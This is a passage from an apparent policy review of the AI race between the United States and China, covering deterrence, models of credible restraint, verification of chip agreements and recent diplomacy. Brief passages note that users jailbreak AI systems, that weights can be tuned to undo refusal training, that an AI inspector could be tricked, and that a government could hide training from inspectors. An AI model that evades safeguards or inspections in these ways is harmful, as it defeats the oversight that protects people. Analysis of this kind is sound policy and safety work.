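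If governments protect their projects anyway, cyberattacks and other sabotage stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence would then rest on the threat of missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid this by having states improve their cyberweapons and put data centres far from cities.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another's data centres over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack more likely if one side could plainly see the other's AI improving itself very quickly, and they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. A threat that becomes credible only at the last moment seems a poor basis for stability. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*,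 cites the whole scheme as an example of hype about how military AI will affect deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They expect capable states to threaten sabotage in any case, and look to stabilising measures to keep the threat under control. Oscar Delaney, who wrote the earlier critique with Wildeford, also presents the scheme as a forecast in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, in which countries fear for their survival and therefore stop their rivals by force. States may well be tempted to do so, but the forecast doesn't settle whether the result would be a standoff or a war. The stabilising measures, above all inspections and agreed limits, also require some of the cooperation that the strategy was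 supposed to do without.

### What the models can establish

Nobody has measured the quantities on which these results depend, such as the enmity between Washington and Beijing or how much speed a developer gains by skipping a month of tests. Tan accepts that neither how bad ruin would be nor the chance that a system is safe can be observed in practice. The percentages are therefore illustrations. If µ were 1 instead of 2, the first row of the earlier table would be 50, 67 and 67 per cent, and there is no evidence for choosing one value over the other.

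The models are more useful for testing general claims. They supply counterexamples to two common ones, that a sufficiently terrible shared danger is bound to make rivals careful and that openness always makes a race safer. One consistent counterexample is enough to refute either as a general rule. The models also show which facts a government should try to find out, such as how soon its rival could deploy and whether that rival would hold back if others did. Events could test Tan's prediction that a limited AI disaster will not slow the race unless it leads governments to change the rewards for winning.

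Neither formal model can show whether reassurance would work, because nobody in them is unsure of the other's motives. Armstrong's teams all have the same level of enmity, and Tan's players can differ only in what they believe about each other's safety. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, but in their model enmity is set at the start and nothing a team does can change it. To study reassurance, a modeller would have to let each side be unsure of the other's motives, as Kydd did, and then find a concession small enough to be safe in a race that a few months might decide.

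## Proposals for making restraint in AI believable

A country that fears its rival's AI can threaten to sabotage it, but the leading country can also try to reduce that fear. Hendrycks and Khoja rule this out because they think no state could trust a rival with superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might earn some of that trust.

Patell and Guest want to avert a preventive war. Nobody knows whether AI can give one country a decisive strategic advantage, but a government that expects the United States to get one may attack before it does. Such a government fears what Patell and Guest call "trampling", an American use of AI that threatens its country's survival. They define restraint as a decision not to trample anyone, even with AI systems that would make it easy. The United States could therefore practise restraint without slowing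 its AI development or giving up its lead. They argue that restraint would serve American interests, and note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

The American government would have to make the promise of restraint, although American companies build the most advanced systems. Rivals may not see much difference between the government and the companies. After AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, became better than any human at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

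### More power and different leaders

A promise of this kind has to hold after the balance of power has changed completely. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. It is a version of Powell's commitment problem. American conduct today is weak evidence of how the United States would act after the shift, because other countries can still retaliate now. Penalties also lose their force. A deposit of 100 billion dollars is a lot of money now, but it might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied.

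The type-shift problem is that a state's decision-makers, or their aims, may change. In most signalling models, a state's preferences are fixed, but voters can replace a president, and a president may come to want dominance once it is achievable. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival has no record of how one would use it and may assume the worst.

### Why some signals prove nothing

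Patell and Guest support their argument with a formal model in which the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to trample the rival.

Suppose that each side loses 10 points in a war and that the rival loses 100 if the United States tramples it. An aggressive United States would gain 50 from trampling the rival, and a restrained one would gain nothing. If the United States leaves the rival alone, both sides get 0.

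Now suppose the United States tries to prove its restraint with a sunk cost, which it bears whatever it does later. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 10 points to avoid the war. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also keep its chance of gaining 50. The aggressive government would match any sacrifice a restrained one would make, so the rival would learn nothing from it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

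Kydd's reassurance game has a more hopeful result because an untrustworthy state in that game gives up an immediate gain when it shows restraint. In the AI game, the aggressive state loses nothing by waiting, since it cannot dominate anyone until it has the AI. The AI game's less hopeful result therefore doesn't apply to a concession that would reduce or delay the future advantage.

Tying a government's hands can make its rival safe without revealing whether the government is aggressive. If the United States would lose at least 50 points by trampling the rival, even an aggressive government would leave the rival alone. Both types of government would accept this penalty to avoid a war, so the rival couldn't tell them apart. A reducible cost, such as a deposit that the United States gets back only if it behaves, can have the same effect.

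| Kind of cost | Example in AI | What an aggressive government would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Money spent on making AI systems obey published rules | Pay and wait |
| Installment | Continued spending on the same research | Pay and wait |
| Tied hands | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | Keep the promise only if disgrace would cost more than dominance is worth |
| Reducible | AI chips or money held by a third party | Keep the promise only if the deposit is worth more than dominance |

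The model can also separate the two types, but only in a strange case. The aggressive government has to prefer war now to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears the rival might catch up, and the penalty for trampling has to be at least 60.

In practice, it is hard to find a penalty worth 50. Voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, as Yoder observed, and would have even less reason to object if their country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a state by refusing to deal with it later, but a dominant state might not need them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might rather be admired and prosperous than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough by itself.

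They also account for the chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive. With these numbers, the rival refrains from war only if it puts that chance at 10 per cent or less. They assume that the changed government would trample, but a penalty of 50 would still deter it unless the new leaders valued dominance more than their predecessors had expected or found a way to escape the penalty. A well-designed penalty therefore protects the rival against a change of leaders better than evidence of the present leaders' good character does.

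### Taking the option away

The United States could instead make trampling impossible, through measures that Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. One version would ensure that American AI systems lacked the dangerous abilities, such as designing radically new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Another would allow these abilities but make the systems refuse to use them, even on the government's orders.

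Neither version is possible with current methods. Dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to find and remove them. Users have repeatedly got AI systems to do things their developers had trained them to refuse. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can cheaply undo that training. A rival would need to know that the model was safe when its developers finished it, that nobody had altered it since, and that the United States was hiding no other powerful systems.

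Even a perfectly obedient system could help scientists invent something that the military later turned into a weapon. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this might also rule out much useful research.

AI systems also help to build their successors, so each system would have to refuse to help build one without the same guarantee. This would make it harder to change a system's goals, and many safety researchers think developers need that ability to prevent accidents. The guarantee might therefore make the United States less likely to attack but more likely to lose control of its AI, which a rival also has reason to fear.

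### Measures a government could begin now

A model specification describes how a developer intends an AI system to behave. The United States could have developers write respect for sovereignty into their specifications, using commitments it has already made in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. This would be a modest signal of restraint even if officials could bypass these provisions. Requiring a public process to change the specification would make the signal slightly stronger, because somebody might notice and object.

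Hardware could enforce some limits more firmly. Engineers have proposed chips with built-in controls on what their owners can do with them. These controls, known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, may take several years to develop.

Patell and Guest also suggest changes inside the American government. It could appoint people with a record of restraint to the most important posts. It could audit any use of AI systems without their usual guarantees. It could also end the waivers that allow the Secretary of Defense to inform only a handful of people in Congress about its most secret weapons programmes.

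Congress could also take more control over decisions to attack. A president can order limited force without asking Congress first, as long as they report it within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. Earlier reform bills might not cover an attack with AI. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress, for example, applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. A first strike with autonomous weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. The president could also order it as a covert action, and then only eight members of Congress might hear of it.

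Most of these measures increase the number of Americans who would have to know about or agree to an attack. That helps only if the rival thinks some of them would object. The measures could also backfire, because new rules for weapons designed by AI might persuade the rival that such weapons are on the way.

Private assurances between diplomats are easy to give, so they prove little. But unlike a one-time sacrifice, regular meetings keep giving the rival new evidence about whether American aims have changed.

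### Deposits and weapons that lock themselves

Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it by breaking its promise. If the United States could take the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest therefore propose depositing AI chips in another country. American companies could keep using the chips over the internet for as long as they liked, but the host country could seize or destroy them.

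The deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from dominance, and an aggressive United States might try to recover it by force. To do so, the United States would have to attack the rival and seize the chips at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. The host would also gain leverage over the American economy that it could use in unrelated disputes, so Washington would be very careful about where it put the chips.

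Other proposals would limit the weapons themselves. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after its owner has come under attack. Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal, and both sides would have reason to fool their sensors. A missile that shuts down when it enters certain airspace would be easier to build, because it needs only to track its own position.

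Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by locking or destroying important American assets, for instance by cutting power to military data centres. A 2015 United Nations resolution on Iran worked in a similar way. Once a party to the nuclear deal reported a serious breach, sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. A false alarm that disabled weapons would do far more damage than one that restored sanctions. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these arrangements today, and they are not sure it should.

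### A rival with doubts

Patell and Guest think restraint is very hard to make credible to a rival that is certain the United States will gain decisive power, though many policies combined with technical breakthroughs might be enough. They are more hopeful about reassuring a rival that is unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States will get it, or whether the United States would use it against others.

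This uncertainty makes the rival easier to reassure. With the earlier numbers, the rival attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above 10 per cent. If it is certain of American dominance, it will hold off only if it sees at most a 10 per cent chance that the United States would abuse its power. But suppose it sees a 60 per cent chance that decisive power is possible and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would obtain it. It can then accept a one in three chance that the United States would abuse that power. If it also expects to catch up within a few years, American restraint only has to last until then.

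Much of this optimism, however, comes from the rival's doubts about AI, and very little from the American measures. A breakthrough could remove those doubts in a week. Any measure that takes years to set up would have to be ready beforehand, when few people in Washington will see a need for it.

### What inspectors could check

Verification reduces the need for trust by letting each side check what the other is doing. Most proposals for AI focus on chips, because the most advanced systems need many thousands of them and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and divides verification into monitoring known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

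Known sites are the easiest to monitor. Inspectors could install tamper-evident cameras, measure each site's power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks on building designs, which nuclear inspectors already carry out, to make sure a data centre has no concealed rooms. If doubts remained, the operator could switch the chips off.

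New chips are also fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a monitored site.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI searched public sources for large data centres and found sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner does not always reveal which building the chips are in. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A serious effort by governments would find more, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites.

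Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to search. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power. But they consider only technical feasibility, and a government could defeat the scheme long before then by refusing to admit inspectors.

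### What inspectors would probably miss

Even at a known site, inspectors may struggle to tell what the chips are doing. They would want to allow inference, such as answering users' questions, but detect large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a government could disguise training as inference, or divide a training run among several small data centres. Limits on how fast groups of chips can exchange data would hinder training more than inference, but engineers are finding ways to train with slower connections.

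Research on better algorithms is even harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody could find every cluster of that size. But some of the most important ideas work differently at large scale, so researchers would eventually need a bigger and more visible experiment to test them.

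Scher lists 28 ways of checking on AI research, most of which involve monitoring people as well as machines. Only thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people can do this research at the highest level. Governments could interview them, place auditors in their companies and reward whistleblowers. An American programme for reporting financial fraud gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties and has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. These methods would become less useful if AI systems took over the research, because a company can copy an AI system in moments and the copy has no conscience that might lead it to report violations.

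Inspectors would also struggle to check how a government later uses a permitted model, because inspecting the training run would show only how developers built the model.

### What inspection gives away

Inspectors who understand a training run well enough to certify it may learn how to repeat it, which would help a leading country's rival catch up. A full list of the leading country's data centres would also help anyone who wanted to sabotage them.

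One answer is to let AI do the inspecting, as Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest. Scher describes a system that would read a company's code and experiment records and give the inspectors only its verdict. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted all of its code and that nobody had tricked or corrupted the AI reviewer. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require inspectors to protect commercial secrets. It would also let them demand access to suspicious sites, a provision modeled on the treaty banning chemical weapons. No state has yet demanded such access under the chemical weapons treaty.

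Switching the chips off is easy for a rival's inspectors to check and reveals almost nothing about a country's algorithms. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats it as a last resort because the owners would lose all the income from their chips. It also points out that governments might need such drastic steps even if nobody had cheated, since suspicion that monitoring equipment can be fooled could ruin an agreement.

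### An agreement with a time limit

A government that catches a rival cheating also needs time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) shows how that time could shrink during a pause in AI development, even if both countries obeyed the rules.

The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, but it has fewer of them left to pick up as the gap closes. So if the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up rather than six.

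In an agreed pause, both countries stop trying to make AI more capable but keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts late in the pause has more chips, so it catches up faster.

Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both pause and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. Each gets 1 if both race, and a country that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. Both countries would therefore rather cheat than cooperate, which makes them untrustworthy in Kydd's sense. The agreement relies on monitoring alone. A country caught cheating in time gets only 1, because the other restarts its programme. If the chance of being caught is 32 per cent, cheating is worth 2.5 points on average, the same as obeying. Monitoring that catches one cheat in three is therefore enough to deter both countries.

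As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors need to work harder to keep the same chance of catching a cheat in time. Each country gains only 1.5 points by pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept monitoring that takes away more than that.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
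| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would sign. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the limit would fall to month 10.9. If both countries committed to doing the same amount of safety research, the limit would rise to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to them.

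More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original cost of monitoring, the two could never reach an agreement. By comparison, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years.

These dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration, and they can change a great deal. The main calculation assumes fairly mild risks of catastrophe, but in the scenario that supplies the rest of the model, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in one. At that level of danger, the leader would rather let a cheat get ahead than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly until the threat becomes believable, and the agreement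 can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that nobody had broken.

The time limit exists mainly because the countries keep adding chips. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production, which would extend the limit. A cap would not remove the limit if researchers were secretly improving their algorithms on a few machines, as Scher fears.

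### Whether AI can be verified at all

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable". Nuclear weapons require large plants and detectable materials, and chemical weapons leave physical traces. AI, however, is software, so anyone with access to a model can copy it instantly. A developer can also train a model in secret, and testing for a dangerous ability may require building the system that an agreement is supposed to prevent.

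An agreement to limit the largest AI training runs is easier to check than one to limit what AI systems can do, because those runs still require buildings, electricity and chips that a few companies make. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can repeat, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors also have no reliable way to find every copy of a model.

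Dasdan also treats verification as all or nothing. In Gan's model, inspectors who miss two cheats out of three can still deter cheating. But nobody has shown that real inspectors could do even that well, and their task would get harder as developers needed fewer chips. Dasdan's claim may fit AI some years from now better than it fits AI today.

### Which suspicious governments might change course

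A promise or a model specification would not reassure a cautious planner, who prepares for the worst possible result however unlikely it is. A large deposit would not help much either, because it makes an attack less attractive but still possible. The planner would also reject Gan's agreement, because a country that cheated would still have a 68 per cent chance of success under the minimum monitoring needed to deter it.

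The planner would need to see that the rival could not attack successfully. A foreclosure guarantee could show this in principle, but only if the planner could rule out hidden systems. Switching off all the known chips would help as long as the hidden ones were too few to matter.

A government that doubts its rival but weighs the evidence is much easier to reassure. Reforms to American war powers might lower its estimate of the danger by a few points, and a large deposit of chips might lower it further. Inspections would help even if they missed some sites. In the earlier example, the estimate had to fall to 10 per cent, and several weak measures together might achieve that even if no single one could. The measures would have to be reasonably independent, since one determined president might be able to revoke a model specification, an audit rule and a promise on the same day.

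Someone convinced that the rival is acting in bad faith will explain most of this away. They would take new rules for secret weapons as proof that the weapons exist, and an inspection that found nothing as proof that the rival had hidden them well. They might give more weight to things their own country controls. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each use their own intelligence agencies to verify compliance, alongside the joint inspectors. Chips located in China would be even more persuasive to a suspicious person there, but the United States would be very unlikely to agree to put them there.

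Gan's agreement has an unexpected appeal for people with this belief. It assumes that both sides would cheat if they could get away with it, so these people could sign it without changing their opinion of the rival. But they would still have to believe inspectors who reported that the rival was obeying the rules.

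## The record of the United States and China on AI

No agreement lets the United States or China inspect the other's AI programmes, so each government has had to judge the other from speeches, export rules and what companies release. People who study this evidence disagree about whether China is in a race at all.

### Whether China is racing

Many American officials assume that the United States is in an AI race with China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

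Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think China's public statements and conduct do not look like those of a country racing for superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the government does and gain from policies that favour competition.

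Specialists who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 mostly agreed. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that China sees several races and cares most about putting AI to work in factories, robots and household devices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment pointed to the difference in valuations, with OpenAI at nearly 800 billion dollars and the leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies at about 20 billion.

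Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, thinks China is behind in the race because it lacks computing power, not because it has chosen to stay out. The heads of China's top laboratories have complained in public about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal, and in September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba spoke of going beyond that to superintelligence. A State Council plan of 2017 aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. The memo did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the campaigns.

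Most of this evidence is compatible. Some Chinese companies want AGI, the state puts most of its effort into applications, and both are short of chips. How China treats the chips it could have helps show whether it puts applications first by choice or because it lacks chips. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can legally buy is the H200, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that they were ordering very few, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A government that expected the race to end in two years would probably want every H200 it could get, while one preparing for a longer contest might turn them down to help its own chipmakers. But Chinese companies have also rented enough American chips in other countries that Washington wrote a rule against it. On balance, this is evidence against an all-out sprint,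 but much weaker evidence of what China wants in the long run.

Sheehan described people who cannot believe that China is less interested in AGI than they are. They wonder whether its talk of applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". A hidden programme is possible, and small data centres are hard to find. But someone who takes the lack of evidence as a sign that the programme is well hidden has stopped interpreting evidence, as Dulles did with Soviet concessions.

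Chinese observers have made similar inferences about the United States. Chinese military researchers read AlphaGo as an extension of American state power, although Google's London subsidiary DeepMind had developed it. Their guess was plausible, since Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage in 2017. But Google let the contract lapse after its employees protested, which suggests that the government can only partly draw on an American company's abilities. A product launch can look like a military development to Americans too. Those who see the Chinese state behind every DeepSeek release are making the same inference, perhaps with more reason, since a Chinese company would find it harder to refuse its government.

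### A story that could make itself true

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. American officials who believe the story will loosen safety rules and try to keep chips from China. Chinese leaders will then see a rival that talks of winning and is trying to hold China back, and may move money and computing power from factory robots to AGI. The Americans will take this as proof they were right. This would be a security paradox that began with a false belief on only one side.

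The argument is a plausible prediction, but nobody has shown that Beijing changed its AI programme because of what Americans said. As Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race, since it has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling chips to China.

The effect on American regulation is easier to document. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win the AI race. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law. Supporters of the ban warned that China would win without it. OpenAI told the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

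Abiri argues that sacrificing safeguards for speed would fail even on its own terms. It makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow developers down a good deal, and going faster makes a country safer, and Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting protection for a lead of months. Clear rules can help companies, because they then know what they will be liable for. And a country that drops its safeguards makes it easier for others to get the same dangerous abilities.

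The first of these replies is the easiest to challenge. The gap was that small in early 2025, but in May 2026 Remler said the newest American model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". A short lead might also be enough if AI soon speeds up AI research, as people who fear a decisive strategic advantage expect. In that case, though, the leader would be cutting its safety rules just before building the systems hardest to control.

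China has kept adding AI rules, although Abiri's title also implies that both countries are deregulating. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. These rules address political content more than loss of control. Still, a government that thought every month mattered would probably have fewer of them.

### Chip controls as a signal

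In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The stated purpose was to keep American technology out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A lead over China as a whole is a much broader aim than keeping chips from its army.

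Beijing inferred the broader aim from the rule. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China. His government complained to the World Trade Organization, began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and spent more on making its own chips. Washington tightened its controls in 2023 and 2024.

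American export controls on chips are a costly signal of determination, because American companies lose sales every year the controls last. But they don't reveal the motive behind them, since a government that only feared Chinese weapons would impose them, and so would one that wanted to keep China weak permanently. It is hard to design controls that would distinguish the two motives, because the same processor can run a hospital's software or be used to design a missile.

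A dispute in the autumn of 2025 shows how a rule that one government considers routine can look hostile to the other. In late September Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, and described this as closing a loophole. Beijing saw it as a breach of a trade truce and announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. Trump then threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. On 30 October he and Xi met in South Korea, and the two governments agreed to suspend the measures for a year. The escalation stopped because each government could badly hurt the other's economy, and it did so without either having to change its opinion of the other first.

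Relaxing the controls did little to reassure Beijing. In July 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Within weeks Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chips contained hidden means of controlling them from abroad. In December Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200. Both decisions gave up a little of the American lead and might have counted as concessions if Lutnick had not already said that the point was to make China dependent.

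### Talks in Geneva and an understanding in Lima

The two governments first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi seemed serious about an emergency channel for AI. A large American delegation went to Geneva in May 2024 to follow up, but four attendees told the newspaper that the delegation was soon disappointed. The Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

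Sullivan said afterwards that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The country that is behind has some reason to think so, because an equal limit on both sides would preserve the leader's advantage. The Los Angeles Times described an opposite American worry, that China would stress how far behind it is to win easier terms. The newspaper cited China's entry into the World Trade Organization and talks on cyberattacks under President Obama, which led to agreements that Washington now thinks put American companies at a disadvantage. Even if neither country wants war, an agreement would confirm the Chinese suspicion if it froze the gap between them, and the American one if it let China narrow it.

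Almost everything known about the mood in Geneva comes from Americans. Chinese delegates might say they brought up export controls because those were the most harmful thing the United States was doing to China in AI.

In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This would still allow an AI system to analyse warnings of an attack and advise the people who decide, so some reports overstated the agreement when they said it kept AI out of nuclear command altogether. Neither leader gave up anything he was known to want or offered a way to verify compliance. Sullivan valued the agreement mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found little interest.

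### The alarm over Claude Mythos

The administration's interest grew in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company kept it from the public. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in both capitals led officials to quietly discuss an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. That visit and Xi's visit to Washington in September produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

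So the talks resumed without any concession from either side. A private company had demonstrated a danger, and both governments took it more seriously than each other's warnings. Both could worry that such a model would escape control or that somebody would copy it, but Beijing could also worry about the Americans having it first. Support for the talks was weak in Washington too. Aalok Mehta, another specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that almost no American policymakers wanted formal discussions with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything.

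### The September dialogue

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI. Xi then came to Washington. According to China's account of the talks, cited by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and prevent the misuse of AI together.

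At the end of the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese version uses "AI". The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and his officials now use "super intelligence" for all AI.

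The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspected the two countries could agree to little more than this. At a panel reported by VOA, he said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

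### New chip rules three days before a summit

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet again, the US Commerce Department released a rule on renting chips. Earlier controls covered the sale of chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still use the same chips over the internet in somebody else's data centre. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give companies headquartered in China, or in some twenty other places, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers also need licences for most advanced chips they send to Indonesia,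 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government thinks smugglers divert them.

The department called the rule a logical extension of the existing restrictions, meant to stop companies from getting around them. Officials will consider applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes the rule as the Trump administration's most significant effort so far to control AI exports.

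The next day, Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry had called the rule "typical economic coercion". The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

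The rule's design makes the Chinese reading more plausible. It sorts customers mainly by headquarters location, so a Chinese drug-discovery company needs the same licence as one that works for the army. The main exception is for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The limit of 750 chips is also low, since the most advanced systems need many thousands. If Washington feared only the largest training runs, it could have set the limit much higher, although a low limit also makes it harder to split a large run among many small customers.

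Domestic politics explains some of the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls, had just resigned after reports of an affair with an employee of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny over the possible diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys American export law. Senators were attacking Lutnick for weak enforcement, and the Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, told Global Times that the rule was a hasty product of political pressure and rivalry between departments (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). If Chen is right, the rule is weak evidence that American aims had changed since September. But Beijing would have little reason to feel reassured, because a scandal could undo a president's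 assurances within weeks.

### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

China went ahead with the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which offers little assurance to anyone worried about the next president.

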